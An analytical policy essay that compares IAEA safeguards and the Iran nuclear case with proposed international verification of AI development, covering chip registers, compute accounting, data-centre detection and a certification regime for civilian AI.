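The agency's Statute does not define non-compliance. The Board decides by a majority of votes cast, not counting abstentions. Thirteen of its 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). An election can therefore change a state's chance of being found non-compliant. Other negotiations between governments can also affect it. India voted against Iran in 2005 while negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and critics in Delhi saw the vote as part of what India gave in return.

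Between 2003 and 2005 the Board also dealt with undeclared nuclear work in three other countries:

| State | What it had not declared | How the agency learned of it | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Centrifuges and documents for a weapon design, bought from a smuggling network | The government renounced its programme in December 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States | Found non-compliance in March 2004, commended Libya and told the Security Council "for information" |
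| South Korea | Laser enrichment of about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, and separation of a little plutonium in the early 1980s | The government disclosed it in 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol | Expressed serious concern, with no finding |
| Egypt | Uranium compounds and small irradiation experiments, some as late as 2003 | The agency asked about papers that Egyptian scientists had published | Discussed the failures in March 2005, with no finding |
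| Iran | Imported uranium, enrichment by centrifuge and laser, and separation of a little plutonium | An opposition group's announcement, followed by inspections | Found non-compliance in September 2005 and referred Iran in 2006 |

South Korea and Egypt had handled tiny quantities of nuclear material and mostly cooperated once questioned, while Iran had hidden a large programme for years and kept changing its account. But South Korean scientists had enriched some uranium to 77 per cent, well above anything inspectors then knew Iran to have made. South Korea and Egypt were also both American allies. If failing to report enrichment is non-compliance, it is hard to see why that finding should depend on what else a state has done.

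Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009) that the agency should have treated South Korea and Egypt as non-compliant too. Consistent findings would make the threat of a finding more believable. The probability of a finding in the deterrence condition is the cheating government's own estimate, and a government with allies on the Board may put it close to zero. Inconsistent findings also give an accused state an easy defence, which Iran has used extensively.

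Defenders of discretion worry most that governments might not admit violations if every admission led to a finding. South Korea came forward voluntarily. Discretion can also protect a productive negotiation. While the Board held back, Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, and inspectors learned a good deal about its programme. States could also stay just below a fixed threshold, and a low one would turn bookkeeping mistakes into international incidents.

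The Libyan case suggests a way to avoid most of these problems. The Board made a formal finding against Libya, but no penalty followed because Libya was giving up its programme. An agreement could set fixed criteria for findings and allow discretion over the consequences. A government that confessed would still be somewhat embarrassed, but it could expect leniency, and the Board would not have to pretend that a breach was something else. The remaining objection is that negotiators often want ambiguity, as the Europeans did in 2003, because a government may refuse to talk once it has been publicly condemned.

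### How snapback turned the veto round

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to keep no more than about 200 kg of enriched uranium, enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent, and accept close monitoring. Its *breakout time*, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. In return the Security Council lifted its sanctions.

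The Western governments worried that Iran might break the deal and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. They therefore negotiated a procedure, called *snapback*, for bringing back the old ones:

1. A participant in the deal that believes another is violating it complains to a commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. The participants' foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once then have another 15 days. The commission gets five more days to consider the advisory board's opinion, which binds nobody.
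3. If the complainant is still unsatisfied, it notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
4. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the lifting of sanctions. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
5. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions apply again when the 30 days run out.

New sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. Under snapback, continuing the sanctions relief required the same. Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, and neither Russia nor China could prevent this. The WTO's reverse consensus is similar in that inaction favours the complainant.

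The two procedures differ in who decides that a violation has occurred. Brazil had to win before a panel and an appeals court before it could use reverse consensus against American cotton subsidies. Under Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the nuclear deal, a participant only had to believe there had been significant non-performance to trigger snapback. Snapback thus removed one government's power to block a penalty by giving another the power to impose it without an adjudicator. Russia and China could accept this partly because they had already voted for the sanctions and the procedure would expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

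The whole procedure could take 65 days, much less than a breakout time of a year, so in theory sanctions could return well before Iran could build a bomb.

The United States broke the deal first. In May 2018 the Trump administration left it and reimposed US sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. In the deterrence condition, this made *q*, the chance of being punished despite complying, very high, so Iran had less to gain from complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

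In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed or declined to support it, and the Council's president took no action. The American government then declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost everyone else continued to treat them as not in force.

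### The finding of June 2025 and the bombing

Inspectors had meanwhile spent years asking Iran about traces of uranium at places it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

The Board gave two grounds, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). One was that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The other was that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, the same standard that the Board had applied to North Korea. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that there was no evidence of non-compliance or diversion and that the resolution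 was "legally flawed", according to the Permanent Mission of Iran to the UN in Vienna (2026). The Board had not accused Iran of diversion, so the lack of evidence of diversion did not answer its findings.

On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next morning and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

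Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the agency's legal authority as cover for the attacks. Israel had been preparing for months, so the timing does not show that the agency's finding caused the attacks. The timing may still affect how other states behave, because a government that expects bombing to follow an adverse finding will be more reluctant to tell inspectors where its most valuable material is.

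### The return of the sanctions

Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before snapback would have expired. They had offered to postpone snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September GMT.

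Iran, Russia and China say that they did not. They argue that the Europeans had lost the right to enforce the deal because they had broken it, by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping some sanctions beyond the agreed date. They also say that the Europeans skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans reply that they had used that procedure in January 2020 and had never left the deal, and that Iran held nearly fifty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

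The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. It requires a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, and it does not exclude a participant whose own record is open to criticism. The argument about fairness is harder to dismiss, because Iran had kept the limits for a year after the United States reimposed sanctions, and the Europeans could not make up Iran's losses. No court has ruled on the dispute. In practice, some states now regard the sanctions as law and others do not.

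The second group includes China, the main buyer of Iran's oil. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that Russia and China reject the legitimacy of the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions, which effectively blocks its work. Snapback prevented them from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it could not force them to help carry the sanctions out.

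### A second referral, and no prospect of a penalty

The Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, 454 days later. The first time, the gap was 133 days. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. The Statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK government statement made jointly with France, Germany and the United States, calls the report "a mandatory obligation" but also lists the meetings at which the Board had deferred it to give Iran another chance.

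Waiting was defensible at first, because a referral might have ended what little cooperation remained, but by the four governments' own account the delay achieved nothing. If the Board can postpone a mandatory duty for fifteen months, fixed criteria for findings would need fixed deadlines as well.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. Russia and China also issued a joint statement with Iran, saying that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). They could not keep the subject off the Council's agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Kayhan (2026), an Iranian newspaper, reports that they lost such a vote by eleven to two, and the Council met on 27 October. Either country could still veto any new sanction. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group,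 which analyses conflicts, told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

### What inspectors no longer know

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July 2025. The agency answered that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement by itself. On 9 September, in Cairo, the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. By November, Iran had taken no steps to carry them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

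On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped inspections a second time. Since then inspectors have returned to the Bushehr power reactor but not to the enrichment plants. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had shown no sign of attempts to rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Arab News. He added that nothing could replace access for inspectors.

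The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg as a significant quantity, so this would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

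Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of this uranium is now, or how much of it survived the attacks. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. It relied partly on seals and cameras, which let inspectors carry an old measurement forward without weighing everything again. Once that monitoring is interrupted, inspectors lose *continuity of knowledge* and can recover it only by finding and measuring the material. The same applies to 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, as The Business Times reported in November. The agency also does not know exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is.

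In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This reflects the limits of what inspectors can establish and does not mean that Iran has moved uranium to a weapons programme. The figure of 440.9 kg is for the stock in June 2025, some of which may lie under rubble.

How much suspicion a refused inspection should arouse depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. Suppose a state that had diverted uranium would turn inspectors away 95 times in 100, and an innocent one ten times in 100. An observer who began with a 20 per cent suspicion of diversion should raise it to about 70 per cent after a refusal. But a state at war has another reason to refuse, because a list of where its uranium is stored could be used to choose targets. If an innocent state at war would refuse 80 times in 100, the same refusal should raise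 the suspicion only to about 23 per cent.

Najafi, speaking for Iran, told the Board in September that granting safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and Iran has since ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions. The lack of safe access is a plausible reason for keeping inspectors out of a damaged tunnel, but a less persuasive one for sending the agency no written account of the material, which Iran's safeguards agreement requires "without delay". Iran could answer that a leaked account would be as useful to an attacker as a visit. The Board can reasonably hold Iran in breach for withholding the information, but a claim that Iran is building a bomb needs other evidence.

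### What Wasil and Brundage conclude for AI

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, written before the bombing, Akash Wasil (2024), a researcher on AI and national security, uses Iran to test the idea. He concludes that an international inspectorate is valuable because it supplies information that governments trust, but that enforcement depends on the major powers. One of them can block a penalty or leave an agreement that the other side is keeping, as the United States did in 2018. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect constant compliance. In his view, an AI agreement could be temporary if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to build and control advanced systems safely.

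Wasil noted in 2024 that the nuclear deal had not fully dissolved. It has since done so, which strengthens his point about the major powers. His argument about time is harder to assess from this case. Iran kept the deal's main limits for about three and a half years, from January 2016 to July 2019, and within two years of abandoning them it was enriching uranium to a much higher level than before the deal. A pause of that length would help with AI only if researchers used it well and developers did not spend it preparing to catch up.

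Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the bombing. He supports such a body and thinks the supply of AI chips is easier to monitor than nuclear material, because a single company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. He wants the body to have access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. But he points out that the IAEA arguably had similar access and a similar reputation, and governments broadly accepted its account of Iran's enrichment. Inspectors could not tell those governments what to do about a state that saw its security differently from its neighbours. An AI body may therefore be necessary, but it would not be enough by itself.

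He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but American and Israeli officials still disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. He expects that an international AI body could track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the largest thousand. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up research.

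Brundage worries most about breakout time. A dangerous change in an AI system might take months, but he thinks it could conceivably take hours or even seconds. Snapback could take up to 65 days, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran 455 days after the Board's first finding against the country. He suggests that trusted AI systems might one day do some of the auditing, though nobody yet knows how well. Automated auditors could detect violations sooner, but governments would still have to agree on a response.

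Brundage could write that nobody really doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, but the agency can no longer reach a conclusion about the uranium that matters most. Its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, when the attempt to stop the programme by force ended those visits. If a government bombed a suspected data centre but missed copies of the model held elsewhere, inspectors might likewise lose access to the sites they already knew about.

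## Applying IAEA inspection methods to AI chips and training runs

An inspectorate for AI would need to find out which chips a data centre holds and what they are computing. Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She considers how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

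She discusses three of the tools at length. She gives her highest rating to a public database of AI news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments. The IAEA has a similar database for nuclear matters, where software adds new items twice a day and estimates their relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard them. A research group could build the AI version without any government's permission. She gives a medium rating to more voluntary reporting by developers. They already publish *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and they could add how much computing power they used. She gives her lowest rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit.

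Counting chips is not difficult, but Krawec rates the inventory low because no international body has the power to demand one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate a register of chips and their locations "high" and think it could be ready within a year. But they assume that the major powers want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted security after 11 September 2001. The ratings can both be right because only the second assumes this political will.

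Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that something still has to be invented, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year. Scher and Thiergart made the estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them.

| IAEA tool | Nearest counterpart for AI | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
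| Declarations | Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High, under a year | Millions of chips were already in use before anyone kept a register |
| Material accounting | Adding up the computation a data centre has done | Medium, under a year | Chips repeat some operations, so honest totals may not match |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras on the racks, and enclosures that show tampering | High; under a year for cameras, 1 to 5 years for enclosures | A chip can break the rules without moving |
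| Sampling | Re-running parts of a recorded computation | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Computation leaves no residue unless somebody records it |
| Satellite imagery | Images of cooling and power equipment | High, under a year | Small data centres look like ordinary buildings |
| State-level evaluation | Comparing declarations, inspections and outside information | Not rated | A yearly review is slow compared with a training run |

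### Counting declared chips

Each owner would report the number, type and location of its AI chips to a register and update the entry after a sale. Inspectors would then visit and check a random sample. If a data centre declared 10,000 chips but had secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere and replaced them with dummies, inspectors who tested 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. Because a state can copy serial numbers, each chip would need to contain a secret key that inspectors could use to verify its identity.

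Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because inspectors can count them individually, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor. A shortfall therefore cannot be a measurement error. Between inspections, cameras and jointly guarded entrances would show whether anyone had moved chips in or out.

Inspectors could make some checks remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspection of data centres as relatively established, including walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It proposes these checks for enforcing American export controls, partly as a trial for later international agreements. Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less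 than 150 km from the server. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years to develop this method, because a government holding the chip might extract the key it uses to reply and let another machine answer.

### Finding undeclared data centres

The IAEA learned in Iraq that it could account well for declared nuclear material and still know nothing about undeclared material. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* divides ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the hardware. Only methods that work without the state's permission can help detect a site it denies having.

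*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what satellites could see of data centres of different sizes, measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In a 2025 test that the paper cites, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test, on sites that nobody was hiding. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that disguised its cooling equipment might hide even a 10,000-chip site from them.

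Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors follow the chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement could track new chips from the start. Older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. They expect that more work would trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

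A secret data centre also needs people to build and run it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three are security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They think any one layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues disagree about the human layers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from Oxford, they consider these layers quick to set up but too unreliable to verify an agreement alone.

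The Oxford view seems safer, because a government can staff a small secret site with loyal people and threaten the rest. But human sources have found things that inspectors missed. An exiled opposition group was the first to name Iran's Natanz site, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA's monitoring with uncovering the country's undeclared enrichment.

### Accounting for what the chips computed

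A count of chips shows how much a data centre could compute but not what it did. Operators would have to keep records of use, and inspectors would have to test them. The calculation resembles the one for missing plutonium:

unexplained computation = chips × time × speed − verified computation

If each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them can do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors can verify nine tenths of this computation, the remaining tenth is still enough for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out such a run, they would have to verify more than 92 per cent, and more than 99 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors have the same problem with plutonium at large reprocessing plants.

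Even an honest developer's records may not match the amount of computation its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips have done 1.5 × 10^25. An operator hiding a second run could claim that repeated calculations account for the difference.

Inspectors could test the records by re-running part of the computation. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat those calculations on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If one interval in a hundred were false, and re-running always exposed a false one, 300 checks would again give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. In a run divided into 10,000 intervals,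 that would mean repeating 3 per cent of them. It might still be impossible to prove that only the declared calculation could have produced the model.

Re-running a computation also depends on the operator having kept the records. In North Korea, isotopes in the waste contradicted the government's account years after the reprocessing, but a deleted computation leaves no similar residue to sample. Inspectors would need a record made at the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making one at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence to test the operator's claims against, but it would not help them find undeclared chips.

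Inspectors can also compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as medium, at one to two years, and warn that a mixture of old and new chips makes the comparison harder. The method would also miss small additions, since sixteen undeclared H100s would raise the consumption of a 10-megawatt site by less than 0.2 per cent.

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that states could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only months to design and install, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, though they note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because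 Scher also co-wrote Harack's study and Brundage co-wrote both Harack's and Baker's.

### How long a forbidden run would take

One draft treaty from 2025 would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, ban those above 10^24, and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. The time needed to reach a limit is the limit divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip:

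| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |

The assumed speed is about half the H100's peak at the precision common in training. Two other assumptions behind the table are that the chips run without interruption and that large clusters are as efficient as small ones, although large clusters lose time exchanging data. Less precise arithmetic could make a run faster. The figures leave out the experiments that developers usually carry out before a large run. Those experiments would give inspectors more time to notice something.

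A government with 1,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, at a site a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect. An inspectorate that worked to the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting the diversion of separated plutonium would be too late to detect the run before it finished.

The same arithmetic gives a rough AI equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, namely the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run before inspectors noticed:

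chips = limit ÷ (speed of one chip × detection time)

If inspectors took a month to detect a training run of 10^24 FLOP, about 770 H100s would be enough to finish it in that time. If they took a year, 63 would be enough. The million or so chips whose owners may be unknown are about 1,300 times the larger number, though nobody has shown that they are all held by people who would misuse them or that anyone could gather them in one place.

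Sixteen chips pose more risk than their four-year training time suggests, because better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires. If that computation fell by two thirds a year, a developer with 16 chips who waited 16 months before starting could match the four-year run with 11 months of computing, for a total of two years and three months.

### What a perfect chip count leaves open

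Even if inspectors knew the location of every chip, they could not always tell training from inference, because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. The two tend to draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20 per cent slower, which a government could easily tolerate. A better method would let inspectors read the code once while they measured the power use of an approved task. They could then return only when the pattern changed.

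Limiting the connections between chips might work better. When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange *gradients*, the large sets of corrections to the model's internal numbers. Groups of chips that answer questions only need to pass text in and out. An agreement could therefore let chips communicate quickly within a group of, say, 128 and only slowly with anything outside it. Scher and Thiergart rate this method highly and think it could be ready within a year and work without anyone reading code. But it would hamper legitimate work with images and video, and researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so the method would better suit a higher limit on training compute.

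A state could also split one large run into several small ones, each below the limit. Training normally starts from random numbers, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors should be able to reproduce them. This would make it easy to spot a supposedly new run that started from a half-trained model. But developers have good reasons to build on earlier models, so the agreement would have to say whether the computation spent on those models counts towards the new model's limit. It would also have to say how to count runs shared between countries.

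Permitted and forbidden research may involve almost identical work. Two laboratories could train similar models on the same biology papers, one to recognise and refuse dangerous questions, the other to answer them. Inspectors with full access to the code could see what each program does but not how its owner intends to use it. This is another example of Brundage's "last mile" problem. An agreement can avoid some disputes by defining forbidden work through things inspectors can observe, such as a model's size or test results. Baker and colleagues caution that somebody must still show that such rules reduce the danger.

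A fixed limit on training computation also allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the computation needed falls by two thirds a year, a model that requires 10^25 FLOP today will fit under a cap of 10^24 in about two years. Lowering the cap to 10^23 FLOP would cut the significant quantity for a one-month detection time from 770 chips to 77, few enough to fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as limits are lowered, the search for hidden sites will fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones.

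Inspectors could refer unresolved questions to adjudicators, but some of these questions arise from gaps in the rules, which more evidence would not settle. For example, a panel could decide whether two training runs count as one only if the agreement defined a training run.

### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Critics of the comparison with nuclear safeguards say that software has no equivalent of fissile material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but judging what an AI system can do requires abilities comparable to the system's own. Unless this problem is solved, the paper argues, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's structure but lack its means of verification. A finished model is also a file that anybody who has it can copy in minutes, and the copy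 weighs nothing and emits no radiation.

Supporters reply that the chips, unlike the model, are physical. They are scarce, and a large number of them needs a lot of space and electricity. Only a few firms can make them. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on three producers of fast memory and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could halt production in an emergency and that a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible for now. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

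The reply works for large training runs, but it does not fully answer the objection. Chip controls limit who can train a model, and they reveal little about what the finished model can do or who has a copy. Inspectors also cannot treat possession of AI chips as suspicious, because thousands of companies have an ordinary use for them, whereas few civilian programmes need weapons-grade uranium. AI chips are hard to separate from consumer hardware, since Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised chips.

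AI chips might be better compared to centrifuges than to uranium. Chips and centrifuges are both machines that produce something dangerous and can be used again to produce more. But chips, unlike centrifuges, leave no particles for inspectors to find. The case for building an inspectorate around chips is strong while dangerous models need thousands of them, and it weakens as that number falls.

As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, governments rather than the IAEA control exports of nuclear equipment, partly through a group of supplier countries, and an AI body would depend on similar decisions outside its mandate.

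### Protecting trade and military secrets

Re-running a computation requires the model, its code and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If governments ran the leading projects, Scher and Thiergart think this information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to check a computation without seeing it:

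1. Equipment in the data centre turns the model, code and data into short codes called *cryptographic commitments*. Nobody can work backwards from a code to the data, and any change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The state gives inspectors the codes and keeps the data.
3. Later, the state sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes.
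4. The other side supplies its own tests, which also stay secret. Only an agreed result leaves the building, for example whether the run exceeded a limit.

Both sides would have to trust the neutral data centre completely, and Scher and Thiergart think building it could take one to six years. Some chips, including the H100, can already process data without revealing it to their operator, but it is unclear whether this protection would hold against an intelligence agency with physical access to the chip. Inspectors also cannot check a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Harack and colleagues would therefore do much of the monitoring with simpler devices that the two sides could make together in older factories.

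Governments could avoid some of this wait by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could read the code on site and live there, with little contact with home. That might be acceptable for a commercial data centre, but an army would probably refuse. The agreement could treat refusal as a breach, which is an option Baker and colleagues mention and one the IAEA's Board took with North Korea. Every state with a legitimate military secret would then have to choose between revealing it and being found in breach.

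Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors are less likely to see that equipment by accident. They also want researchers to study containerised data centres for military use, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. An ordinary chip register would list that location, which raises the same fear of targeting as an inventory of Iran's uranium. Location signals that show roughly where a chip is without giving its address could be a compromise.

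## Certifying states and restricting trade with those that fail

An AI body could avoid handling companies' secrets by inspecting governments instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation (IAIO) that would certify states whose AI regulation met minimum standards. Certified states would ban imports that embody AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states AI chips and other inputs. The IAIO would verify compliance and rule on violations, and governments would impose the penalties under their own trade laws.

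The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee air safety, and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that publishes lists of states with weak controls on money laundering. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the organisation and rely on the trade restrictions to get other states to join.

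### What the organisation would certify

The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning everything except the systems that governments build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. It would work in four steps:

1. National regulators and the IAIO agree on standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
2. Each state puts the standards into law, and its own regulator licenses and checks companies.
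3. The IAIO examines whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. The IAIO grants or refuses a certificate, and certified states open or close their markets accordingly.

A leading AI state would not have to let foreign officials into its companies' laboratories. A state without enough expert staff could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. But the IAIO would depend on each regulator's honesty. If a government wanted a secret training run, its regulator would not report it, and auditors who reviewed the law and interviewed the staff might not notice.

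*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade, so each is tempted to keep buying and let the others bear the cost of a ban. In the strong version, a state must write the bans into its law to get a certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem, because states would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator.

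Trade bans would take effect without a new vote in any parliament, but only after the International AI Organization (IAIO) had withdrawn the violator's certificate, and members who feared the economic damage could vote to leave it in place. Protecting a violator would be harder if certificates expired every year unless the board renewed them. The snapback mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked in a similar way, since Iran's sanctions relief ended unless the Security Council voted to continue it. However, a hostile minority could then cut off an innocent state's trade by blocking its renewal.

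### Who would decide, and who would hear an appeal

Trager and colleagues want a board with members from leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They also want procedures that stop governments from using certification for unrelated political ends. They leave much else to negotiation, including how to write the standards. They would like states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already proposed an organisation of the same name. It predicted that states would at first be reluctant to hand over decisions that affect national security, but concluded that a body with binding powers over rules, disputes and enforcement would regulate AI better.

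The voting rule would matter most when the accused state is powerful. Trager and colleagues list three ways to give some states extra influence: weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus. Consensus would let an accused member protect its own certificate, as GATT members could block rulings against themselves. If every state joined and votes were proportional to GDP, the United States would have about a quarter of the votes and China about a sixth. If withdrawing a certificate required two thirds of the votes, neither could block it alone, but the two together could, as could the United States with a few large allies.

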